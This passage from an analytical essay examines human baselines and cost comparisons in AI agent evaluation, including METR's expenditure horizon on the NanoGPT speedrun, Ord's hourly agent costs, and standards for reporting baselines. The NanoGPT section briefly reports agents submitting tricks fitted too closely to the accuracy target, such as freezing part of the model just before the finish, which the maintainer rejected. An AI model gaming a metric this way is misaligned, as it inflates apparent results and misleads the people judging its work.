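The closer the agent's curve comes to the straight human line, the more a small error in the human price moves the crossing, and METR warns that the measure is then unstable. The measure also has no finite value if the agent does better at every budget. TasteVal may already be such a case, since Claude Opus 5.5 did slightly better than the best expert at about a thirtieth of the cost. When there is no finite value, METR's review suggests comparing what the agent and a person cost at a fixed score.

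A company that can use both should switch to people well before the horizon. In the example, once the company has spent $625 on the agent, each further dollar adds more if it goes to people. Spending $2,500 on only the agent or only people gives a 1% improvement. Spending $625 on the agent and $1,875 on people gives 0.5% + 0.75% = 1.25%. This assumes that the agent's early gains don't make further improvements harder for people to find.

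Running the agent twice wouldn't necessarily double its gain. METR explains this with an "apple-picking" model, in which an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement. It finds those cheaply, and later runs add little. People can find other kinds, so their progress doesn't stall at the same point.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

METR introduced the expenditure horizon in July 2026 and tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Every entry runs on eight H100 chips and must reach the same accuracy, but contestants may change anything about the training method. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 records cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

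Recent progress in the contest has come in many small steps, so a price per 1% is a suitable measure. The contest also has some connection to real AI development. In an earlier note on it, METR points out that larger models such as Kimi K2 have since been trained with Muon, a method invented in the contest.

The contributors weren't paid by the hour, so METR estimated what their work would cost. It interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. They recalled spending 142 hours on improvements that added up to 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 read the code and discussion behind each record and estimate the hours, which gave about 10 hours per 1%. On the six records from the interviews, the AI's total was 37% lower than the contributors'. For one record, it estimated about seven hours, while the contributor remembered 40, much of it spent on reading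 and experiments that left no trace in the code. METR multiplied the AI's hours by 1.58 to match the interviews, which raised the AI-based estimate to about 16 hours per 1%.

Sixteen hours of work cost $2,400 at $150 an hour, a rate based on a $300,000 starting salary for a junior AI researcher. METR rounded this to $2,500. At the same rate, all the human work on the contest, about 1,650 hours, cost about $250,000.

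METR then had six models try to improve on record 78, which trained the model in 85.56 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days on a single run. The money covered the AI model and the chips for its experiments, and experiments took 70–90% of it in most runs. Training times vary by chance, so METR reran every claimed improvement at least 40 times. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 showed no improvement when rerun, so their horizon was $0. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300.

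Opus 4.8 did best, with a speedup of about 1.5% and a horizon of $3,300, which is 1.3% of the estimated cost of all the human work. GPT-5.5 had a speedup of about 1% and a horizon of $2,300. Neither was a good buy at the full $10,000, since people would have delivered Opus 4.8's improvement for about $3,750 at METR's price. METR concludes that autonomous agents had so far made little difference to progress on the contest.

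The contest's maintainer reviewed the two best models' changes and would have accepted about 70% of them, but these accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's faster data loading and rejected tricks fitted too closely to the accuracy target, such as freezing part of the model just before the finish. Most of the other changes tuned settings, which is less useful for other models. If only the accepted share of the speedup counted all along the curves, the horizons would be at most about $2,000 for Opus 4.8 and $1,150 for GPT-5.5.

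Starting from record 78 may have made the agents look worse. Four earlier records credit an AI agent alongside a person, including one shortly before record 78, so some of the improvements that agents find easily had already been made. METR first tried starting from a much older record, but discarded those runs because the models appeared to remember improvements that people had made later. None of the models knew of any records after number 78 when METR asked.

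### How the horizon moves with the price of people

The human price leaves out time spent thinking and chatting about ideas, which came to roughly 500 hours over the year for one contributor, spread over 18 records. Adding about 28 hours to every contributor's records would roughly double the labor to 32 hours per 1%. METR also left out what people spent on chips, though it counted the agents' experiments. That omission matters less, because the two contributors spent about $3,000–$4,000 each across 25 records. This adds something like $170 per 1% if their other records were as large as the six in the interviews.

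METR recalculated the horizons at human prices of $1,000, $2,500 and $10,000 per 1%. Dividing a horizon by the human price gives the agent's gain at the crossing. Opus 4.8's horizon was $120 at $1,000 per 1%, so it had gained 0.12% by then. Its gain was 1.32% at $2,500 per 1% and 1.44% at $10,000. An agent's best result so far can't get worse as it spends more, so its gain at the crossing for a price between two of these must lie between the two gains. The next table uses these limits to give a range for the horizon at other prices.

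| Human hours per 1% | Hourly rate | Human price per 1% | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $47 (average cost to a US private employer) | $750 | Under $90 | Under $120 |
| METR's low case | – | $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| 10 (the AI's estimate, uncorrected) | $150 | $1,500 | $180–$1,980 | $240–$1,380 |
| 14 (interviews) | $150 | $2,100 | $250–$2,770 | $340–$1,930 |
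| 16 (METR's main case) | $150 | $2,500, rounded | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| 26 (upper end of the correction) | $150 | $3,900 | $5,100–$5,600 | $3,600–$3,700 |
| 32 (with background thinking) | $150 | $4,800 | $6,300–$6,900 | $4,400–$4,500 |
| METR's high case | – | $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Paying an ordinary wage instead of an AI researcher's would shrink Opus 4.8's horizon from $3,300 to less than $90, although few people at that wage could do the work. Doubling the hours would roughly double the horizon. Opus 4.8's curve climbs steeply up to a few thousand dollars and then goes almost flat, rather than following the square-root law. The horizon moves roughly in proportion to the human price on the flat part and much faster on the steep part, where raising the price from $1,000 to $2,500 multiplies the horizon by 27.

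METR argues that the efficiency gain from using agents should be fairly stable even if the human price is wrong. This holds above $2,500, where Opus 4.8's gain at the crossing barely changes, but not below, since at $1,000 the gain is only a tenth as large. GPT-5.5 is also slightly ahead of Opus 4.8 at $1,000, which reverses their order. The $14,400 horizon exceeds Opus 4.8's budget. It assumes the model would have found nothing more after its first $10,000, so a longer run could only raise it.

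The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR didn't test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. It also couldn't have tested GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.5, which came out later. A related contest gives some idea of how the newer models might do. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 runs in which 18 models tried to reach an accuracy target in fewer training steps. They did this by improving the optimizer, the part of the program that adjusts the model being trained. They started from 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600, so reaching 2,945 would have closed half the gap.

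| Model | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed by the best run | Length of that run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 days |

Fable 5 was only slightly ahead of Opus 5 after a day but well ahead by the end, partly because it kept working for three times as long. Opus 5 closed considerably more of the gap than Opus 4.8 in about the same time, so its horizon in METR's contest would probably be longer. Prime Intellect doesn't report costs in dollars, so nobody can calculate a horizon from these results.

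METR's study also covers only agents working alone. A researcher who uses an agent for the parts it does well might score above both curves, and METR says testing this would take a controlled experiment.

### Are agents becoming dearer compared with people?

METR's time horizon doesn't fix a budget for the agent, so a model can reach a longer horizon by spending more. Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), asked whether this was happening. He took a METR chart of time horizon against spending and calculated an hourly cost for each model:

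hourly cost = cost of running the agent on a task ÷ hours the task takes a person

An agent that spends $26 on a task that takes a person two hours costs $13 an hour, however quickly it finishes. The human software engineer on the same chart costs about $120 an hour. Ord looked at the point on each curve where the hourly cost is lowest and at points near the model's limit, where spending more hardly lengthens the tasks it can do.

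| Model and point on its curve | Hourly cost | Share of the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, cheapest point | $0.40 | 0.3% |
| Grok 4, where its curve levels off | $13 | 11% |
| GPT-5, 45-minute tasks | $13 | 11% |
| GPT-5, two-hour tasks | $120 | 100% |
| o3, cheapest point | $40 | 33% |
| o3, 90-minute tasks (its limit) | $350 | 290% |

Going from 45-minute to two-hour tasks raises the cost of a GPT-5 run from about $10 to $240, an increase of about 25 times for a task less than three times as long. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord concludes that part of METR's trend comes from spending that can't keep growing, and that practical use will fall increasingly far behind the trend.

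The evidence for a rise is thin, as Ord acknowledges. It comes from a handful of models, and he compared their costs with their horizons without plotting either against release date. The prices for OpenAI's models were estimates and may be several times too high. He found a smaller gap between OpenAI's models and the others on a later METR chart that counts tokens, the units of text a model processes. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which includes that chart, METR warns that token counts aren't directly comparable between models either.

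METR's earlier results are much more favourable to AI agents. In its first round of time-horizon measurements, more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a person would have charged at $143.61 an hour, the average pay of a mid-level Google engineer. That rate is only 20% above Ord's, so wages explain little of the difference. The choice of runs matters far more, because METR counted successful runs on tasks of every length, most of them well within the models' abilities, while Ord's highest figures are for tasks at a model's limit, where half the runs fail.

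Failed runs raise the price further. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025), a framework that METR's review describes, divides the cost of one attempt by its chance of success. At a 50% success rate, o3's $350 becomes $700 for each hour of human work completed. Even $700 is optimistic, because the formula assumes a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt, and GPT-5 consistently failed about a third of the tasks near its horizon.

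An evaluator must also decide how much of the spending to count. METR keeps its agents running until their results stop improving, and often longer. It allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, though the gains beyond five million were modest. Counting the whole allowance could make the agent look six times as expensive as it would with a five-million-token limit, even though its time horizon would be almost the same.

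Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons why the cost of a run can rise. The agent may be doing longer tasks, for which a person would also charge more, or it may be using more compute relative to the human cost of the same work. Suppose last year's agent cost $6 on a one-hour task and this year's costs $24 on a four-hour task. A person charging $120 an hour would cost $120 for the first task and $480 for the second, so the agent costs 5% as much as the person in both years, and the fourfold rise in its bill hasn't made it less competitive on cost. If this year's agent cost $96 instead, it would cost 20% as much as the person.

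Ord's hourly cost already divides by the length of the task, so his finding, if it holds up, is that cost grows faster than task length. We can't tell from total spending whether this is happening. TechRadar reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October 2026, up from $1,500 in September. Eight hours of human work at METR's rate of $150 an hour would cost $1,200. The researchers may have delegated more tasks, longer tasks or tasks nearer the agents' limits, and only the last would support Ord's argument.

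Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* objects that all of Ord's models were state of the art when they came out. The price of reaching any given level of ability drops quickly afterwards, so a two-hour task that costs $240 on a new model may soon cost far less on a later one. Prices at the frontier can still rise in the meantime, and Ord expects buyers to have to wait for costs to fall, but how long they will wait is in dispute. Ord's figures near the limit are relevant to a company that needs the newest model's full ability today. If the company can wait, or its tasks are well within an older model's range, the price of a fixed ability matters more.

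All of these ratios depend on METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans, and METR (2026) says that top engineers would be faster than its contractors. Grok 4 costs $13 an hour near its limit, about a ninth of the human rate. That advantage disappears if the right comparison is with someone who knows the project and works nine times as fast. An error of the same proportion on every task would not change Ord's upward trend in hourly costs, but if METR overestimates human times mainly on long tasks, those costs rise more steeply than they appear to.

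## Which baseline suits which question, and what should be reported?

A baseline that suits one question can be misleading for another. The table lists six common questions and, for each, the people whose results would answer it.

| Question | Suitable baseline | Common substitute | Error from the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should a firm replace the people doing a job? | Those people in their usual conditions, at full cost | Newcomers' hours at a published wage | Savings too large or too small |
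| Does AI exceed human ability? | The best available experts, with enough time and good incentives | The average of whoever took part | "Superhuman" too early |
| Is the agent's finished work as good as a professional's? | A second professional, judged by the same graders | A 50% win rate | Parity declared too early or too late |
| Does AI help people? | The same people with and without it | AI alone against people alone | No information about the combination |
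| How fast is AI improving? | Any baseline that stays fixed | A new group of people each time | Changes in the people look like changes in AI |
| Does AI match people in general? | A representative sample of adults | Specialists | AI looks further behind than it is |

In the first row, two errors can partly cancel. Suppose a company's clerk does a job in one hour and costs the company $47 an hour, the average for a US private employer including benefits. An evaluator who times a newcomer at four hours and applies the median wage of $24.51 prices the job at $98. That is about twice the right figure, because the hours are four times too high and the rate is about half what it should be. If the newcomer had taken two hours, the errors would have nearly cancelled, giving an estimate of $49.

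The difference between an average participant and a strong one shows up even with two people per task. *AppSci-Bench* gives both human scores for each of its seven tasks. The agent beat the weaker attempt on four tasks, the average of the two on three, and the stronger attempt on one. Across all seven tasks, the agent averaged 54%, compared with 49% for the weaker human attempts, 66% for the stronger ones and 58% for both together. Depending on the baseline, an evaluator could therefore have reported the agent as slightly above or well below human level. The agent's figure comes from successful builds only, which may overstate its performance.

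For claims about people in general, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, given the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI. That is a sensible standard for general ability but a poor one for most paid work, because a client who needs a contract reviewed would hire someone with relevant expertise.

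To track progress, an evaluator needs a stable baseline more than a fair one, since a constant error leaves the growth rate unchanged. Remeasuring people each year can hide an agent's progress if they are allowed to use AI. If next year's *AppSci-Bench* participants had a better coding assistant, their scores would rise along with the agent's, and the agent would seem to have stopped improving. Comparing each model only with its predecessor causes a different problem, which *STREAM (ChemBio)* calls ratcheting. Each new model looks only a little better than the last, so readers lose sight of how capable the models have become.

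### Keeping the person, the agent or both

*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) criticises judging AI mainly by whether it beats people at separate tasks. Many firms have people and agents working together, so the firms see only the joint result. To decide whether to keep the arrangement, they also need to know how well the people and the agents would each have done alone.

Comparing people who use AI with people working alone can lead to a different recommendation than comparing them with the AI alone. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, reanalysed two medical studies in which clinicians judged the same cases with and without AI, covering six settings and 8,723 judgments. In all six, clinicians did better with AI than without it, and the AI alone did better still. An evaluator who made only the first comparison would have recommended the second-best option.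 On a coding benchmark, people and the agent together did best, passing 31.11% of tasks, compared with 18.89% for people alone and 0.67% for the agent alone.

Repeating every task both ways would settle the matter, but a senior engineer's time is expensive. Khosravi and Huo propose replaying a random selection of tasks, with the odds chosen to get the most information from a fixed budget. Their method has three steps:

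1. On a small pilot set, the evaluator runs all three arrangements. The results give a first estimate of each gain and train a model to predict the missing scores from records such as test failures and running time.
2. Each remaining task gets two replay probabilities, one for the person alone and one for the agent alone. The evaluator draws the replays at random.
3. The evaluator estimates the gain on every task and averages the estimates.

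For one task and one of the two baselines, the estimated gain is

gain = T − m − (R ÷ q)(Y − m)

- T is the score of the person and agent together.
- m is the predicted score of the baseline.
- Y is the baseline's actual score, known only after a replay.
- R is 1 if the evaluator replayed the task and 0 otherwise.
- q is the probability of a replay.

Suppose the pair scored 80, the model predicts that the person alone would score 70, and q is 0.25. Without a replay, the estimated gain is 10. If a replay shows that the person alone scores 60, the error of −10 counts four times, and the estimate becomes 80 − 70 + 40 = 50. Over many such draws the average is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 50 = 20, which is the true gain. Bad predictions therefore don't bias the result, but they make it noisier. The variance of the estimate for one task is

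variance = κ + average of (s ÷ q)

where s is the expected squared error of the prediction and κ (kappa) is the part that replays can't reduce. The best probabilities for a given baseline are proportional to √(s ÷ c), where c is the cost of a replay, up to a limit of 1. A task that costs four times as much to replay gets half the probability, other things being equal.

In an invented example, half the tasks are routine, and on those the model predicts the human score to within about 5 points. On the other half, it is typically off by 30 points. Each human replay costs $100, and the budget allows $35 per task.

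| Method | Routine tasks replayed | Unusual tasks replayed | Average of s ÷ q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal odds | 35% | 35% | 1,321 |
| Square-root rule | 10% | 60% | 875 |

With equal odds, the evaluator would have to spend $53 per task to match the second row.

The rule also shifts money towards whichever comparison is closer to failing. The number of tasks needed grows with the variance divided by the square of the gain. Suppose the gain estimates have a standard deviation of 30 points, and the test has a 5% risk of a false claim and an 80% chance of detecting a real gain. Establishing a 10-point gain then takes about 77 tasks, and a 2-point gain takes about 1,930. When the pair beats the person by 10 points and the agent by only 2, most of the money should go on agent-only replays.

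In simulations where one comparison was much harder than the other, the new rule correctly found that the pair beat both alternatives 77.1% of the time, against 65.1% for a standard method that ignores how close each comparison is to failing. When the comparisons were equally hard, the new rule did worse, at 39.1% against 44.4%. On data modelled on a real chest X-ray study, with a fifth of the full replay budget, the new rule's typical error was two thirds of the standard method's but still about as large as the gain it was estimating. The pilot also takes extra work, so the new rule suits a firm with thousands of similar tasks better than a benchmark with 50.

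### How many baseliners are enough?

People's scores differ, so the average of a small group can be far from the average of the people they represent. The usual 95% margin is

margin = t × SD ÷ √n

where n is the number of people and SD is the standard deviation of their scores. The multiplier t is larger for small groups, because a few people also give a poor idea of how much scores vary.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* gives an example baseline in which 15 experts average 62%, with a 95% interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. This implies a standard deviation of about 20 points. The next table assumes the same standard deviation, a human average of 60% and an AI score of 75%.

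| Baseliners | t | Margin | Plausible human average | AI's score ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | ±50 points | 10% to 100% | 0.75 to 7.3 |
| 12 | 2.20 | ±13 points | 47% to 73% | 1.03 to 1.59 |
| 50 | 2.01 | ±6 points | 54% to 66% | 1.14 to 1.38 |

A baseline of three people is too small to show whether the AI is ahead. Twelve people are enough, but the AI's lead could still be anywhere from 3% to 59%. A wider spread of 30 points is plausible for the 12 accountants, whose scores ran from 0% to about 90%. With that spread, their average was 37% but the true average could be anywhere from 18% to 56%. That range just includes the 55% that the task authors expected of a mid-level accountant.

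Some people take several times as long as others on the same task, so the margin of error on an average time is given as a factor. Based on METR's estimate of this variation, the average of three people's times on one task is within a factor of 2.6 of the true average 95% of the time. The factor is 1.6 for 12 people and 1.3 for 50.

A power calculation estimates how many people an evaluator needs to detect a gap of a given size. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, an evaluator needs about 32 people for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap between the average person and an AI whose score is known exactly. Detecting a 5-point gap takes about 126 people. An expert's attempt cost $9,123 in TasteVal, and at that price 32 attempts would cost about $292,000 and 126 would cost about $1.15 million. Many evaluators will therefore be able to make claims only about large gaps.

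Adding people to a baseline reduces random error but not bias. *PICon* (2026), a test of whether AI characters stay consistent in interviews, used snowball sampling, in which participants recruit people they know. It added people in five waves, from 20 to 63, and stopped when the averages settled. This check was weak because each enlarged group included the previous one. The last comparison was between 63 people and 53 of the same people, so a large difference was unlikely. The group also leaned towards Korean nationals, and further waves of acquaintances might not have changed that.

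### What the guidance asks for

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) give the broadest review of practice in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning. They argue that claims of "super-human" performance rest on baselines that are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to measure the difference between humans and AI. Their framework for designing, running and reporting baselines combines research on AI evaluation with measurement theory, which studies whether a test measures what it is meant to measure and would give similar results if repeated. They condensed the framework into a checklist, which they used to identify shortcomings in 115 human baselines for AI models.

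*STREAM (ChemBio)*, published soon afterwards, cites Wei and colleagues for much of its advice on human baselines. Besides details of who took part and what resources they had, it makes these recommendations:

- Evaluators should use a power calculation to choose the number of people, since small samples are a frequent weakness.
- People and AI need comparable summary figures, both with a measure of uncertainty.
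- Evaluators should disclose any differences between the two tests, such as a shortened version for people.
- Participants need enough time, suitable tools and a reason to try hard. A half-hearted human effort makes the AI look better.

Under the standard, a report should also include details that few benchmark reports emphasise, such as how much time people actually spent, how the evaluator motivated them, and any signs of poor effort. A developer with no human baseline has to explain why and offer another comparison. Acceptable reasons include high cost, legal limits, danger, and evidence that models already perform far better than experts.

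The standard covers tests of chemical and biological knowledge, so it has no rules on prices. For economic tasks, an evaluation should also disclose:

- the hourly rate, whether it includes benefits, and whether it belongs to the people whose hours the evaluator used
- which human times the evaluator measured, which it estimated, and who made the estimates
- the cost of checking the agent's work and redoing failures
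- the number of attempts and the budget on each side
- the main result recalculated with at least one other reasonable baseline

The most useful thing to report is each person's score and time, with names removed. Readers can then calculate the mean, median or best result themselves, as they can with the scores in *AppSci-Bench*.

Official guidance is less helpful on this subject. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) compiles good practice for evaluating general-purpose AI models, partly for companies that must do so under the EU's AI Act. It covers benchmarks and uplift studies, which measure how much AI improves people's performance. A later RAND report by Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, draws on interviews with 16 people who run uplift studies. It documents solutions such as shared task libraries and version numbers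 for the test software, which would help keep a baseline fixed.

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI bodies from ten members including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, published the best-practice document *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It advises evaluators to consider human or AI baselines, depending on their purpose, and to use statistically robust baselines when comparing AI with alternatives. But it excludes tests of agents, uplift studies, assessments of expert-level work and the interpretation of results, which are the areas where the choice of human baseline matters most for economic tasks.

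### What evaluators disclose in practice

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checks three companies' reports from spring 2025 against the STREAM criteria, which didn't exist when the reports were written. The best-documented test in each report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for OpenAI's o3, 11 of 23 for Anthropic's Claude 4, and 5 of 19 for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

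Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it had reached expert level. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly level with them on the others. However, on one test, a set of virology problems, the experts had to pick every correct answer and the model only one. This difference in format can change scores substantially. OpenAI's o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the easier version of that test, but 44% and 35% on the harder one.

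The quality of human baselines in 2026 is uneven. *SciPredict* (2026), which asks models to predict the results of experiments, recruited experts for its baseline separately from those who built the benchmark and matched the questions to each person's field. Three quarters of the baseline experts had doctorates, and the published percentages suggest there were 39 people in the group. Like the models, they answered each question twice, before and after reading background material.

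*Think Fast* (2026), a study of AI time horizons, recruited people through its researchers' professional networks. It reports 733 attempts and 495 successes but not the number of participants, because its two sets of records had no common identifier for each person, so readers can't tell whether a few quick people supplied most of the times.

*VISTA* describes a much larger effort for ARC-AGI-3, with 486 members of the public, none selected for special skills, but only ten people played each game. A game could enter the benchmark if two of them finished it. When the number of finishers is even, the baseline is the higher of the two middle action counts, so if only two people completed a final level, the human baseline is the action count of the less efficient player.

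### Are human baselines running out?

Barton argues that the traditional human baseline is becoming harder to use because benchmark writers keep making tasks harder until models fail. Some tasks now take several experts tens of hours to build, and one person would need similar time and help to complete them. Barton thinks this shift makes sense because work that only AI can do in full is probably some of the most valuable. Cars, for example, raise productivity by moving people at 60 miles an hour, and nobody judges them by whether a person could run that fast. On this view, benchmark writers should look for tasks that were once impossible or too expensive.

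Benchmarks also become outdated quickly, so an expensive human baseline may be useful for only a year or two. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) notes that models took about three years to pass 90% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. FrontierMath, whose problems take experts hours or days, was released in November 2024. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 40.7% of the problems in its three easier tiers and 31.3% of those in the hardest.

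Some human-based measures stop working when agents get too good. METR's review of metrics quotes the UK AI Security Institute, which limited agents to 2.5 million tokens because their success rates were otherwise too high to calculate a time horizon. A horizon measured that way partly reflects the limit. Comparing costs at a fixed score still works if some person can reach that score, and it suits Barton's example of a car. A person can walk 60 miles in about 20 hours, which is a fair basis for valuing the car even though nobody can run at 60 miles an hour.

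Human baselines are worth keeping partly because they could help with prediction. METR points out in its review that if an agent's ability, measured in human hours, were stable across tasks, an evaluator could predict its success on a new task without testing it. That condition is hard to meet, since human time predicts AI success well in software but poorly in some other kinds of work. Human results also provide a fixed reference point, which comparisons between models lack. And people are still the main alternative for a firm deciding whether to use an agent, since even the best agents fail most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

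Barton's evidence suggests that human baselines are still possible but are becoming more expensive. At TasteVal's rate of $119 an hour, a task that needs five experts for 20 hours each costs $11,900 per team, or about $143,000 for 12 teams. Evaluators could afford this for a few tasks but not for hundreds. Where AI is clearly ahead, they can skip precise human scores and measure only what people would charge for the same result, which takes fewer participants and is what a buyer needs to know.
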